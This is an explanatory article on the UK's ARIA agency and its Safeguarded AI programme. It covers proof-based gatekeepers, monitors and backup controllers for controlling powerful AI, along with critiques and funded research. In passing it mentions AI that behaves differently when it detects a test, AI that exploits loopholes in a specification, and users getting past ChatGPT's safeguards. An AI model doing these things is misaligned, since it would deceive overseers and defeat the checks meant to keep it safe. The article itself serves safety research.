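# ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and its Safeguarded AI programme

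## Background: how ARIA was set up, how it funds research, and what formal verification is

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that pays for scientific research with a high chance of failure but large benefits if it succeeds. Parliament passed the law creating it in 2022, and it opened in January 2023. ARIA hires scientists and engineers for fixed terms as programme directors, gives each a budget for a research goal they design, and lets them stop or redirect projects as they learn. One of its programmes, the £59m Safeguarded AI, began as a plan to let a powerful AI system act only when a machine-checked proof put an upper limit on the chance of harm. Since November 2025, the programme has dropped parts of that plan, and it now builds tools for proving software correct with the help of AI, starting with cybersecurity.

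### The American model

The United States founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik. *R&D Moonshot?*, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, credits DARPA's willingness to take risks and its long time horizons with work that led towards the internet and GPS. British admirers, most prominently Boris Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings, wanted a similar agency in the UK. The UK's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, mostly funds proposals that panels of other researchers have ranked, and these panels tend to score risky proposals lower.

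The government promised a new research funder in December 2019 and committed £800m to it in July 2020. In its *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), BEIS, then the business department, described the model it meant to copy: long programmes, each under one manager who coordinates the separate projects and has wide freedom over spending, and a culture that accepts failure. BEIS expected ARIA to reach only a small fraction of its goals, but hoped that work on the rest would produce useful by-products, as when scientists pursuing an unworkable technology discover a workable one.

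Two later American agencies, ARPA-E for energy and ARPA-H for health, had already applied the model outside defence. The American budgets given here are rounded figures from the mid-2020s.

| Agency | Yearly budget | Mission | Customer for the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | about $4bn | Technology for US national security | The US armed forces |
| ARPA-E | about $0.5bn | Energy technology | None guaranteed; utilities and private firms decide |
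| ARPA-H | about $1.5bn | Health | None guaranteed, though federal insurance pays for much American care |
| ARIA | £152m spent in 2025–26 | Any science; the law names no field | None guaranteed |

ARIA's lack of a built-in customer probably matters more than its smaller budget. A DARPA manager can take a working prototype to a military service that has money to buy it, whereas an ARIA programme director has to find a company, an investor or a government department willing to continue the work.

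### What the 2022 Act did

Section 3 of the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* allows ARIA to "give particular weight" to the benefits of research that "carries a high risk of failure", but does not require it to. In practice, ARIA would probably use the section to defend itself if an auditor or a committee of MPs asked why it had spent public money on something that did not work.

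The Act places stronger limits on ministers. The Secretary of State can direct ARIA's work only on grounds of national security. The chair appoints the executive members of the board, except for the first chief executive, and the Secretary of State can refuse consent only on those same grounds. Ministers cannot dissolve the agency before February 2032, and after that they would need the approval of both Houses of Parliament. Ministers still make the grants that fund ARIA and can attach conditions to them. They also appoint the chair and most of the other non-executive members, and can remove them on any ground they consider appropriate. ARIA therefore has a good deal of freedom in choosing research but much less say over its funding.

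Two exemptions caused most of the argument. The Act exempted ARIA from the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which then governed how public bodies buy goods and services. It also left ARIA off the list of bodies that must answer requests from the public for information they hold under the Freedom of Information Act 2000.

Ministers gave their reasons in the UK government's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* policy statement (2021). They said that programme managers needed quick access to suppliers, for instance of new scientific equipment, and that a small body with "minimal administrative capacity" should not have to process information requests. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates information rights, later quoted this passage. A ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament also says that ARIA should be able to buy quickly, much as a private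 company does.

Campaigners immediately attacked ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. Statewatch (2021) published a statement from the Campaign for Freedom of Information, which called the exemption "wholly unjustified" because the Act already protects commercial secrets and research interests. The charity mySociety (2021) repeated the campaign's point that DARPA itself has to answer requests under the equivalent US law. In the Lords, Viscount Stansgate cited a briefing in which the Information Commissioner's Office strongly supported making ARIA subject to the Act, according to the News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption*.

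Ministers then refused a request from the news site openDemocracy for the evidence behind the exemption (*Labour calls on government to come clean in secrecy row*). In April 2022 the regulator, the ICO, ruled that the public interest favoured disclosure and gave the department 35 days to comply (*Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy*, 2022). Experts quoted in openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) thought the released discussions confirmed that the government's case was weak.

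John Womersley, a former head of one of the UK's research councils, took a more relaxed view in *Freedom of information rules are a poor tool for scrutinising research funding*. He wrote that he would not have given ARIA a blanket exemption from freedom of information law, because it "just looks bad". But he found many of the objections knee-jerk and saw freedom of information as more an operational question than an article of faith.

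ARIA faces other checks. The Comptroller and Auditor General audits its accounts, ministers must lay its annual report before Parliament, its papers count as public records, and the Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate it. It must also answer requests for environmental information. Hansard's *ARIA* (2025) records an assurance to the Lords that the agency publishes its replies to those requests, along with quarterly disclosures about its work. Beyond environmental matters, outsiders cannot choose what ARIA must disclose. The argument that exemptions help ARIA move quickly is reasonable for buying laboratory equipment but much weaker for freedom of information, since DARPA has built its reputation while subject to the US Freedom of Information Act.

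### Money and leadership

ARIA was slow to spend its £800m. According to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), it spent £30.7m in 2024–25 and £152.3m in the year to March 2026, when its authorised limit was £183.9m. ARIA does not try to spend up to the limit because it expects to scale, change or stop work during the year. At the end of March 2026 it had 15 programmes, 86 staff and active research agreements worth £514.1m. Universities received 38% of the funding it awarded that year, companies 21%, and recipients outside the UK about 15%. In the June 2025 spending review, the government raised its commitment to at least £1bn for 2025 to 2029, according to Wikipedia's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*.

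The government's first choice as chief executive, the former DARPA deputy director Peter Highnam, withdrew before starting. Ilan Gur, an entrepreneur who had worked at ARPA-E, was the founding chief executive until 1 February 2026. Kathleen Fisher has held the post since 2 February. She is a computer scientist who came from DARPA, where she ran the Information Innovation Office and had earlier created HACMS, a programme on high-assurance software for military systems.

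Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, chaired ARIA from the start while playing a large part in the UK's AI policy. He helped to organise the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister on it. On 2 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced him as its managing director of international affairs, a job that covers its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to stay on as ARIA's chair, but five days later he announced that he would step down. Stan (2026) noted in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that The Guardian described Clifford as forced out under pressure from senior MPs, while he presented the decision as his own.

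Officials had learned of the job on 31 July and in August agreed conditions under which Clifford could stay, including recusal from any decision that might benefit Anthropic, the science minister Chris McDonald (2026) wrote in a letter to Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. After the resignation, McDonald let him remain until 6 November on stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic in that period and had to report to the department every fortnight on how the conditions were working. Onwurah said that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Her questions are fair, because ARIA funds AI hardware, AI agents and AI safety, and recusal could have kept its chair out of much of the board's business. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which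 now sponsors ARIA, promised to start looking for a successor but appears not to have named one by early December 2026.

On 8 September 2026 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee also pressed Fisher on ARIA's investment partnerships with US firms. *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports her reply that the benefits outweighed the risks and that keeping science companies in the UK was "not only Aria's responsibility". ARIA's rules partly address the concern. Partners that help turn research into companies must do their contracted work in the UK and set up operations there, and ARIA puts no capital into their investment funds. But a successful start-up can still move abroad or sell itself to a foreign buyer, and the lack of a guaranteed British customer for the results gives it a reason to do so.

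### From an idea to funded teams

ARIA recruits programme directors in groups; a second group arrived in April 2025. A new director usually begins by defining an opportunity space, ARIA's name for a broad research area that looks important and that few people are exploring. Directors can also join an existing space. The director then publishes a programme thesis, arguing for one specific goal within the space, explaining why it may now be achievable and inviting criticism. Once ARIA approves the programme, the director issues an open call, often divided into numbered technical areas, and chooses teams from universities, companies and non-profit groups. The programme gets between £10m and £100m in total, according to ARIA's *Funding* page.

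The director then manages the teams much more closely than a research council would. Teams report every quarter, and in 2025–26 ARIA added yearly evaluations of whole programmes and benchmarks for single projects. A director can expand projects that are working and move money away from those that aren't. ARIA used this freedom when it changed Safeguarded AI and cancelled funding calls that researchers had been preparing for. Because so much depends on the director, an absence can halt the work. ARIA has paused its programme on collective decision-making, in the space it calls Collective Flourishing, while the programme's director, Nicole Wheeler, is on extended leave.

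Opportunity seeds are much smaller grants, of up to £500,000 per project. They let individual research teams try ideas that fall within an opportunity space but outside any programme. This provides a small hedge in case the director has picked the wrong goal.

ARIA also works with Activation Partners, most of which it pays to supply the engineers, fellowships and help with founding a company that research teams lack. For example, Amodo Design builds prototypes for more than 55 ARIA-funded teams, and the venture firm Pillar VC places AI researchers in British laboratories. Google DeepMind takes part without ARIA funding. ARIA started with nine partners, and its *Building on what works and going further* (2026) announced five more in September 2026.

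Three other programmes directly concern AI. Scaling Compute, which started with £42m under Suraj Bramhavar, looks for much cheaper ways to run AI using principles of computation found in nature. In February 2026 ARIA added £50m for a Scaling Inference Lab, where start-ups can test new AI hardware in complete working systems. Robot Dexterity, a £57m programme under Jenny Read, develops better hardware for robots that handle objects. By late 2026 it was also seeking shared standards for touch data and a partner to turn the results into products. Scaling Trust, with £49.8m under Alex Obadia, is the closest to Safeguarded AI. It funds tools that could let AI agents negotiate and verify one another's claims without trusting each other. It also funds research into provable security guarantees, to replace security that has only held up in tests.

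ARIA pays outside teams to invent methods that may take years to be useful. The AI Security Institute, not ARIA, tests AI companies' models for the government. The institute is part of government and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the time the science department, DSIT, published its report for 2025–26. The two bodies signed a collaboration agreement in July 2025.

### Formal verification

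Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, always meets a stated requirement. Testing runs a program on only some inputs, so it can miss failures on others. Before a system can be verified, someone must write the requirement as a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For a program that sorts numbers, the specification would be that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input, in ascending order.

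A proof that a program meets its specification is a chain of small steps from a description of the program to that statement, each following a fixed rule of logic. A proof checker, a small trusted program, accepts or rejects the chain regardless of who or what wrote it. Checking takes little computation because the checker only compares each step with the rules. Finding a proof is hard because many steps are possible at each point, most of them lead nowhere, and the number of possible chains multiplies with length. An unreliable AI can therefore do the searching, since a sound checker will reject its mistakes. However, the checker cannot detect that the specification left out something important.

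## The original plan, 2022 to 2024: no action without a proof

David Dalrymple, known online as "davidad", worked out the main idea of Safeguarded AI before he became its programme director. He had co-invented a cryptocurrency and led a project at MIT to emulate a worm. In December 2022 he posted an early draft of his plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI system that could end the period in which someone might build a catastrophic AI, without causing a worse catastrophe itself.

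### The Open Agency Architecture

Many AI developers train one large neural network both to interpret a situation and to choose what to do. Dalrymple proposed separating three jobs: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. He took the proposal's name from the researcher Eric Drexler, who had argued against merging planning, action and auditing into "a single opaque process". In Dalrymple's version, people would be able to read the world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's surroundings respond to its actions. The AI would then have to supply a proof that its plan met people's requirements in that model.

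The plan rested on four hypotheses:

- Scientists and AI can build a world model that is accurate enough for the purpose and that people fully understand.
- People can write down a limited set of conditions that rule out catastrophe, without first settling everything humans value.
- Computers can prove that a powerful AI's plan meets those conditions.
- Designers can give the AI a time limit, so that it does not fix the future permanently.

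*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023) explained the second hypothesis with Dalrymple's example that you don't need to understand music to know that it is safe for your hearing below 80 decibels.

Dalrymple thought that if any hypothesis failed, people would find out before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This seems right for the third hypothesis, because a missing proof is obvious. It is less convincing for the first, since a world model can leave out something important and still look complete.

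### From one grand model to separate applications

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Dalrymple and three other AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, found that they were pursuing similar ideas. They later said the meeting was a key cause of their joint paper. ARIA published the first version of Dalrymple's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in February 2024, and the paper followed in May with 17 authors.

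The thesis was more modest than the 2022 post, which Dalrymple soon marked as largely outdated. The post described a single top-level AI that might run for decades. The thesis proposed separate AI controllers for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or running a mobile network, each with a model of its own surroundings. By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted one of them to beat existing methods on both performance and robustness, in an area where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He divided the work into tools (TA1), machine learning (TA2) and applications (TA3), and ARIA later funded separate teams for each.

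Bengio became the programme's scientific director in August 2024. His research fitted the plan closely. He proposed training neural networks to estimate how probable different theories of the world are, given the data, so that an AI would not be confidently wrong in new situations. It is unclear whether he still held the role in late 2026.

### The three parts and their levels

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches with three parts: a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

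They argued that testing alone could not give such a guarantee. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. An AI might also behave differently when it detects a test.

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The numbers are not comparable between columns.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
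|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
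| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None needed; the specification holds in every possible world | Rules that AI writes and people audit part by part | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
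| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Level 6, starting where failure is most likely |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The world model can mix levels, for example by using strict physics to model a sensor and modelling the people around it less strictly.

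The model must also handle two kinds of uncertainty. Sometimes engineers know the odds, as with a well-studied component that fails once in a thousand uses. When they know only a range of possibilities, the proof has to hold for everything in the range.

### How the gatekeeper would work

Dalrymple called the system that enforces all this a gatekeeper. ARIA compared the guarantees it hoped for with those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The process has five steps:

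1. People and AI write the world model and the specification. AI systems of roughly human ability suggest changes, and people audit every change, much as programmers review code. The groups affected decide together how much risk is acceptable.
2. A more powerful AI trains a controller and searches for a certificate, a mathematical object that shows the controller meets the specification and, like a proof, is cheap to check. This AI can be far more capable than people, because nobody has to trust it.
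3. A proof checker accepts or rejects the certificate. If the controller fails, the developers can train it further on the cases where it broke the specification.
4. Once the controller is running, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model and looks for differences that could invalidate the proof.
5. If the monitor finds one, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state.

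Dalrymple also described a version that checks actions one at a time. Before the main controller acts, a fast verifier must confirm that the backup could still recover the system afterwards. If the verifier cannot confirm this, or runs out of time, the backup takes over immediately. This avoids having to prove a large neural network safe in every situation.

Dalrymple's sample specification is stricter about harm than the usual safety test. It requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the controller would harm even one person who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

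### The political bet

A gatekeeper offers no protection if a rival runs powerful AI without one. Dalrymple therefore bet that governments and companies would agree to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. His conditions were that these systems become able to defend humanity against rogue AI in under 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* also describes this consensus as an original aim that the agency has since given up.

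Dalrymple supported the bet with a two-player game. Winning the race with unrestricted AI and no accident scores 1, and a catastrophic accident scores 0. He assumed a 50% chance of an accident with unrestricted AI, a 0.6% chance with guarded AI, and a ten-year wait before guarded AI had made the world safe. These are the average scores for one player:

| | Rival uses guarded AI | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
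| Player uses guarded AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player races | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is using guarded AI or racing. Both outcomes are stable, so the players need to trust each other to reach the good one, where both use guarded AI.

The result also depends heavily on the 50% figure. With Dalrymple's other numbers unchanged, racing against a guarded rival is the better choice if the chance of an accident is below about 34%. A government or company that put that chance at 10% would have no reason to join, even if the technology worked perfectly.

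### A worked example

Suppose an AI controls the water level in a tank. At each step the level rises by 1 with probability 1/3 and falls by 1 with probability 2/3. The level starts at 3, the tank overflows at 10, and the run ends if the tank empties. The specification requires the chance of overflow to be below 1%.

The AI offers this certificate, a danger score for each level x:

V(x) = 2^(x−10)

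The score is 1/128 at the starting level and 1 at overflow. A rise doubles it and a fall halves it, so the average score after one step is (1/3) × 2V(x) + (2/3) × V(x)/2 = V(x). The average therefore stays at 1/128 until the end of the run. Each run that overflows ends with a score of 1, and no run ends with a score below 0, so the chance of overflow cannot exceed 1/128, or about 0.8%.

The exact chance is 7/1023, slightly lower, because runs that empty the tank end with a score of 1/1024 instead of 0. The proof checker only has to confirm the score at overflow, the score at the start and the average after one step, so it doesn't need the exact figure.

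The same certificate works for any rise probability below 1/3, even one that changes from step to step, because the average score then falls. But if the true probability is 1/2, the model is wrong, and the chance of overflow is 30% even though the proof is still valid.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs would apply at best to simplified and uncertain descriptions of the world. His example was NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers had verified that its landing software would run as designed, but had proved nothing about the physical landing on Mars. Similarly, a proof about the tank's software would not show how fast water flows in.

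Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied that a model can be accurate without being exact, because engineers can use a range wide enough to include the true value (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). They also don't need complete data about the starting conditions. For example, the tank's limit of 1/128 covers any starting level below 3.

Wider ranges weaken the guarantee, though. If the rise probability could be up to 0.4, the certificate 1.5^(x−10) limits the chance of overflow to 5.9%. If the rise probability could be up to 1/2, the certificate x/10 gives a limit of 30%. Both proofs are sound, but neither meets the 1% requirement. A commenter on Ammann's post had this difficulty in mind when they called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible".

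The difficulty is more serious for some applications than for others. Engineers can measure the flow into a tank, but biology is much harder. One of the paper's examples is an AI that would verify whether a DNA sequence is safe to make. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

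Steve Omohundro, another co-author, answered in the comments on Dickson's essay that physicists already know the laws behind everyday phenomena, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. The second point is stronger because, as another commenter replied, scientists usually cannot derive everyday behaviour from fundamental physics and depend on measurements and approximations specific to each problem.

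Dalrymple and colleagues answered more generally that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. But people might not be able to read the AI's model. A safety proof also has to cover every relevant way that things could go wrong, whereas an attacker needs only one plan that works.

The monitor is supposed to catch the remaining errors, but a run may end too soon for that. If the tank's true rise probability is 1/2, the average run lasts 21 steps, with ten or eleven rises where the model predicts seven. With a correct model, ten or more rises in 21 steps would still happen about one time in eight, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch the error would often go off when the model is correct.

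A backup controller helps more. A valve that shuts off the water at level 9 prevents overflow whatever the probability of a rise, as long as the valve works and the level never rises by more than 1 per step. Engineers can check those two assumptions much more easily than they can estimate a probability. Short periods between checks help too. If the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe in the model is at least 99% likely to be safe over ten steps, but that lower bound falls to 37% over a thousand.

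### Can anyone model people, or define harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that anyone could build a readable and accurate model of human behaviour, since such a model would amount to a general AI. They suggested listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and proving the system safe in every case. But no such proof exists if the tank's operator can open the inlet at any moment. Engineers would first have to limit what the operator can physically do.

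Conversation has no equivalent of a valve. A commenter asked Ammann how anyone could soundly approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The gatekeeper avoids part of this problem by keeping people from using the most powerful AI directly. That also rules out much of what people want from AI, such as open-ended advice.

The specification can fail even when the model is right. The tank's specification covers only overflow, so a controller that immediately drains the tank satisfies it. Engineers can add rules about minimum level, water quality and flooding downstream, but they may still forget something. A capable AI makes this problem worse because it searches hard for solutions and may find the ones the engineers failed to rule out.

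The paper responded that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. It predicted that AI would help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two versions disagree. It also noted that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. It is hard to define correct object recognition for a self-driving car, but much easier to state that the car must not hit anything.

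Even software can be hard to specify once it interacts with the outside world. Another commenter on Dickson's essay gave the example of proving that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. Even if the program sent only ordinary requests, the proof would need to account for every system that received them. Omohundro answered that the goal was to protect the infrastructure itself, for instance by proving that attackers cannot extract its cryptographic keys. That goal is much narrower and more realistic than proving that a powerful AI is harmless.

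Robin Young argued in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are theoretical as well as practical. Young proved that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Developers can reduce the problem for the gatekeeper by choosing designs that are easy to verify and rejecting the rest, but this doesn't help them write a complete specification.

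Dalrymple also recognised that a reliable way to make AI meet any specification, including a harmful one, would help people with bad intentions, so he planned to keep the machine learning work (TA2) in a secure environment.

### Would anyone pay for it?

Kolly and Segerie liked the plan's ambition but worried about what it would require. They thought the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year, and that the work would need AI that was already close to human ability in most areas. Dalrymple believed that the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's explanation found this very implausible, and doubted that anyone could use the method even to run a provably safe robot factory.

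The 2024 plan reduced the work by starting with narrow applications. Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that developers could reuse a world model and specification for each new AI system, whereas they would have to repeat thorough testing every time. Ammann expected AI to speed up both modelling and proof. AI has since become very good at finding proofs, which leaves the model and the specification as the harder parts.

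Hatfield-Dodds welcomed AI that builds verified software but thought it would be uncompetitive as a replacement for general AI. This objection is hard to answer for the political bet, which needed nearly everyone to accept the restriction. It matters less for power grids and medical devices, where operators already pay for reliability and regulators can insist on it. The commenter who defended part of Ammann's case also singled out software security as worth saving.

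A small demonstration could have answered some of these doubts early. In 2023 Dalrymple's supporters suggested a toy version of the video game Super Mario in which an AI had to cope with uncertain rules. About two years later, a reviewer commenting on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* regretted that nobody had built it, and said the lack of prototypes was their main reason for not recommending such approaches to policymakers.

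## Building the parts, 2024 to 2025: theory, software, governance and trial applications

From 2024, ARIA funded separate teams to build the parts a gatekeeper would need. They have mostly produced papers and prototypes, and none of the results appear to be in routine industrial use. The table follows the programme's 2024 numbering.

| Area | What ARIA wanted | Who received funding | Output by late 2026 |
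|---|---|---|---|
| Theory (TA1.1) | One mathematical language for models, specifications and certificates | 22 projects | Papers, some with prototype code |
| Software (TA1.2) and interfaces (TA1.3) | A working version of the language that non-mathematicians could use | Software companies and research labs | Tools in development |
| Governance (TA1.4) | Ways to decide which risks are acceptable | Six teams | Research on law, voting and public deliberation |
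| Machine learning (TA2) | AI that helps to write models, plans actions and finds proofs | A handful of teams, for 3.5 months | Proposals |
| Applications (TA3) | Trials in real industries | Nine teams | Studies, models and test data, with some pilots |

### A common language for models and proofs

Dalrymple asked the theory teams (TA1.1) to work towards a single dissertation-length document defining the programme's language. People, and later AI systems, would use the language to write world models, specifications, neural-network controllers and certificates. The theory teams were due to hand the document to the software teams in September 2026, but ARIA appears not to have published it. ARIA lists 15 theory projects as active and seven as closed.

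A single language is hard to design because engineers describe different systems in different ways. They might use differential equations for a power grid, probabilities for hospital stock, and a list of states and updates for a computer chip. Many of the teams turned to category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things of any kind connect and combine. At least nine of the 22 project titles mention it or one of its concepts. It is attractive because mathematicians can prove a rule about combining systems once and then use it for all these descriptions.

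The programme also wanted proofs to be compositional, meaning that a proof about a whole system follows from proofs about its parts and a check of how they connect. Suppose one water tank drains into another. Every minute, each tank releases half its water and receives some more. The first tank's engineers assume that at most 5 litres flow in per minute. If the tank starts with at most 10 litres, it keeps at most 5 and gains at most 5 each minute, so it never holds more than 10 or releases more than 5.

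The second tank's engineers assume an inflow of at most 6 litres per minute and show in the same way that their tank never holds more than 12 litres. The first tank releases at most 5 litres per minute, so this assumption is correct and the two proofs together cover the connected pair. If someone later replaces the second tank, engineers only need to check the new tank and the connection.

The amount of work saved grows quickly with the size of the system. Ten parts with 1,000 possible states each have 10^30 combined states, but engineers who check the parts separately have only 10,000 states to check. However, the teams' promises have to match. If the first team had promised only that its tank releases at most 8 litres, the proofs could not be combined, even though the tanks are safe.

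### Combining certificates

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1985. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) extended it to a much wider class of systems. Capucci and Myers both lead theory projects, and each acknowledges an ARIA grant.

They gave two proof rules. One combines certified parts, as with the tanks, provided the parts' promises and the engineers' assumptions about the outside world together imply everything each part assumes. The other transfers a certificate from a simplified model to a detailed one, provided the simplified model correctly tracks the detailed one. Their main theorem shows that both rules follow automatically if mathematicians define certificates for a kind of system in the right form.

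They then applied the idea to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to show that a system settles after a disturbance. A Lyapunov function is a score that is zero when the system is at rest and positive otherwise. Without solving the system's equations, engineers can use them to check that the score falls whenever it is large compared with the disturbance.

For example, let x and y be the distances of the two tanks' levels from their targets, and let a be a disturbance to the first tank's inflow. Suppose the levels follow these equations:

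dx/dt = −x + a

dy/dt = −y + x/2

Take x² and y² as the scores. A little algebra shows that x² changes at a rate of at most a² − x², and y² at a rate of at most x²/4 − y². Adding these gives a limit for the combined score:

d(x² + y²)/dt ≤ a² − ¾(x² + y²)

The combined score therefore falls whenever it exceeds 4/3 of a². The connection has used up a quarter of the first tank's tendency to settle. Capucci and Myers track this amount, which they call slack, and the combined certificate is valid only if some of the tendency remains.

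If all of x reached the second tank instead of half, nothing would remain and the two certificates would not combine. The tanks would still settle, though, and counting the first score twice, as 2x² + y², would give a valid certificate. So when certificates fail to combine, it may be only because the engineers chose unsuitable scores.

The result is theoretical. Lyapunov functions did not fit the main theorem, so Capucci and Myers constructed that case separately, and they left practical tools to future work.

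### Neural networks as certificates

Someone still has to find a certificate for each part. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as certificates for computer chip designs. Mirco Giacobbe leads a theory project, and he and his co-authors acknowledge ARIA for part of the paper's funding. The paper appeared eight months after the programme thesis, so ARIA was probably supporting work that had already begun.

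The method has four steps:

1. A program turns the opposite of the specification into an automaton, a simple machine that watches the chip. The automaton can keep returning to certain marked states forever only if the chip breaks the specification.
2. Random simulations provide training data. The network learns a score that never rises and that falls every time the automaton leaves a marked state.
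3. A solver searches all possible steps of the chip for one where the score breaks this pattern. If it finds one, the researchers add that step to the data and train again.
4. If no such step exists, the proof is complete. The score cannot fall forever, so the automaton cannot keep returning to marked states.

One example is a buffer that repeatedly fills with seven packets and then empties. The specification requires the buffer to become full again and again, so a run violates it if, after some point, the buffer is never full. The score here counts down from 14 to 1 and reaches 1 when the buffer is full, which rules out such a run.

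Giacobbe and colleagues compared their prototype with existing tools on 194 tasks, allowing up to five hours for each. The prototype solved 180, while the best commercial tool solved 156 and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57 respectively. This is a strong result for networks with hidden layers of just eight and five neurons.

The totals overstate the lead, because the tasks are variants of only ten designs. The prototype beat the best commercial tool on three designs, tied on four and lost on three. It failed all ten versions of a VGA design because training got stuck. On another design, it took minutes on tasks that its rivals finished in under a second.

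Checking also took longer than training on 97% of tasks, although the programme relied on checks being fast. Checking was still easier than solving the whole problem directly.

### Software and interfaces

ARIA set aside £14.2m for software (TA1.2) and interfaces (TA1.3), according to Innovate UK Business Connect, which advertised the funding call in early 2025. ARIA expected to fund three to six teams for 27 to 30 months and to decide after a year whether each should continue. The software teams would turn the theory into a working system with a proof checker and a record of every change to a model. The interfaces would help experts in subjects such as the supply of medicines to write and review models with AI assistants. They would also let people check sample runs for anything that seemed wrong.

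Obsidian Systems is one company working on this. Its *Rigorous engineering for the AI frontier* lists multi-year work on both the formal methods and the software. The research lab Ink & Switch has published a notebook for the programme. One example in the notebook is a surge in vaccine demand during a labour shortage, when a sensible decision at one factory could cause shortages further down the supply chain.

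The start-up HASH is building an interface called UHURA. In ARIA's June interview *HASH* (2026), the start-up's founders explained that a process people describe as ten steps may really have 50 steps and 20 branches. Users need to see different amounts of this detail. Even the programme's teams sometimes discovered late that they meant different things by "model" or "specification". The founders were still discussing design problems and hoped to move into real-world applications over the next year, so UHURA seems to be at the prototype stage.

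The software teams also lost a partner in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled the funding for the machine learning organisation. Under Dalrymple's schedule, that organisation would have approved their requirements by May 2026 and taken over the code in August or September 2027.

### Who decides what is safe enough?

A specification that limits the chance of a flood to 1 in 10,000 needs someone to choose that number. ARIA offered £3.4m for governance research (TA1.4) and chose six teams:

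- The Institute for Law & AI studies how to make AI follow the law.
- The Meaning Alignment Institute is trying to build a research field around better formal models of society.
- The Centre for Future Generations works on how organisations developing advanced AI could use AI in their own governance.
- The University of Birmingham and the German research centre CISPA study how to verify that an AI is safe while protecting private information.
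- The AI & Democracy Foundation works on specifications that come from public deliberation.
- Markus Brill's team at the University of Warwick studies how to combine different people's safety preferences.

Brill's project uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many preferences into one decision. Suppose three groups living below a reservoir would accept yearly flood risks of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 2,700, which mostly reflects the most tolerant group. If that group exaggerated and asked for 1 in 100, the average would rise to about 1 in 300.

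The median stays at 1 in 10,000 in both cases, so the group gains nothing by exaggerating. But the median doesn't reflect how badly a flood would hurt each group. Choices that involve several risks are harder. With three options, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so voting alone may not settle which to choose.

The governance teams also had the more immediate job of testing how the machine learning organisation decided whether to release its work, but that job ended with the organisation. The programme has not yet deployed a system, so nobody has used the teams' methods to set limits for one.

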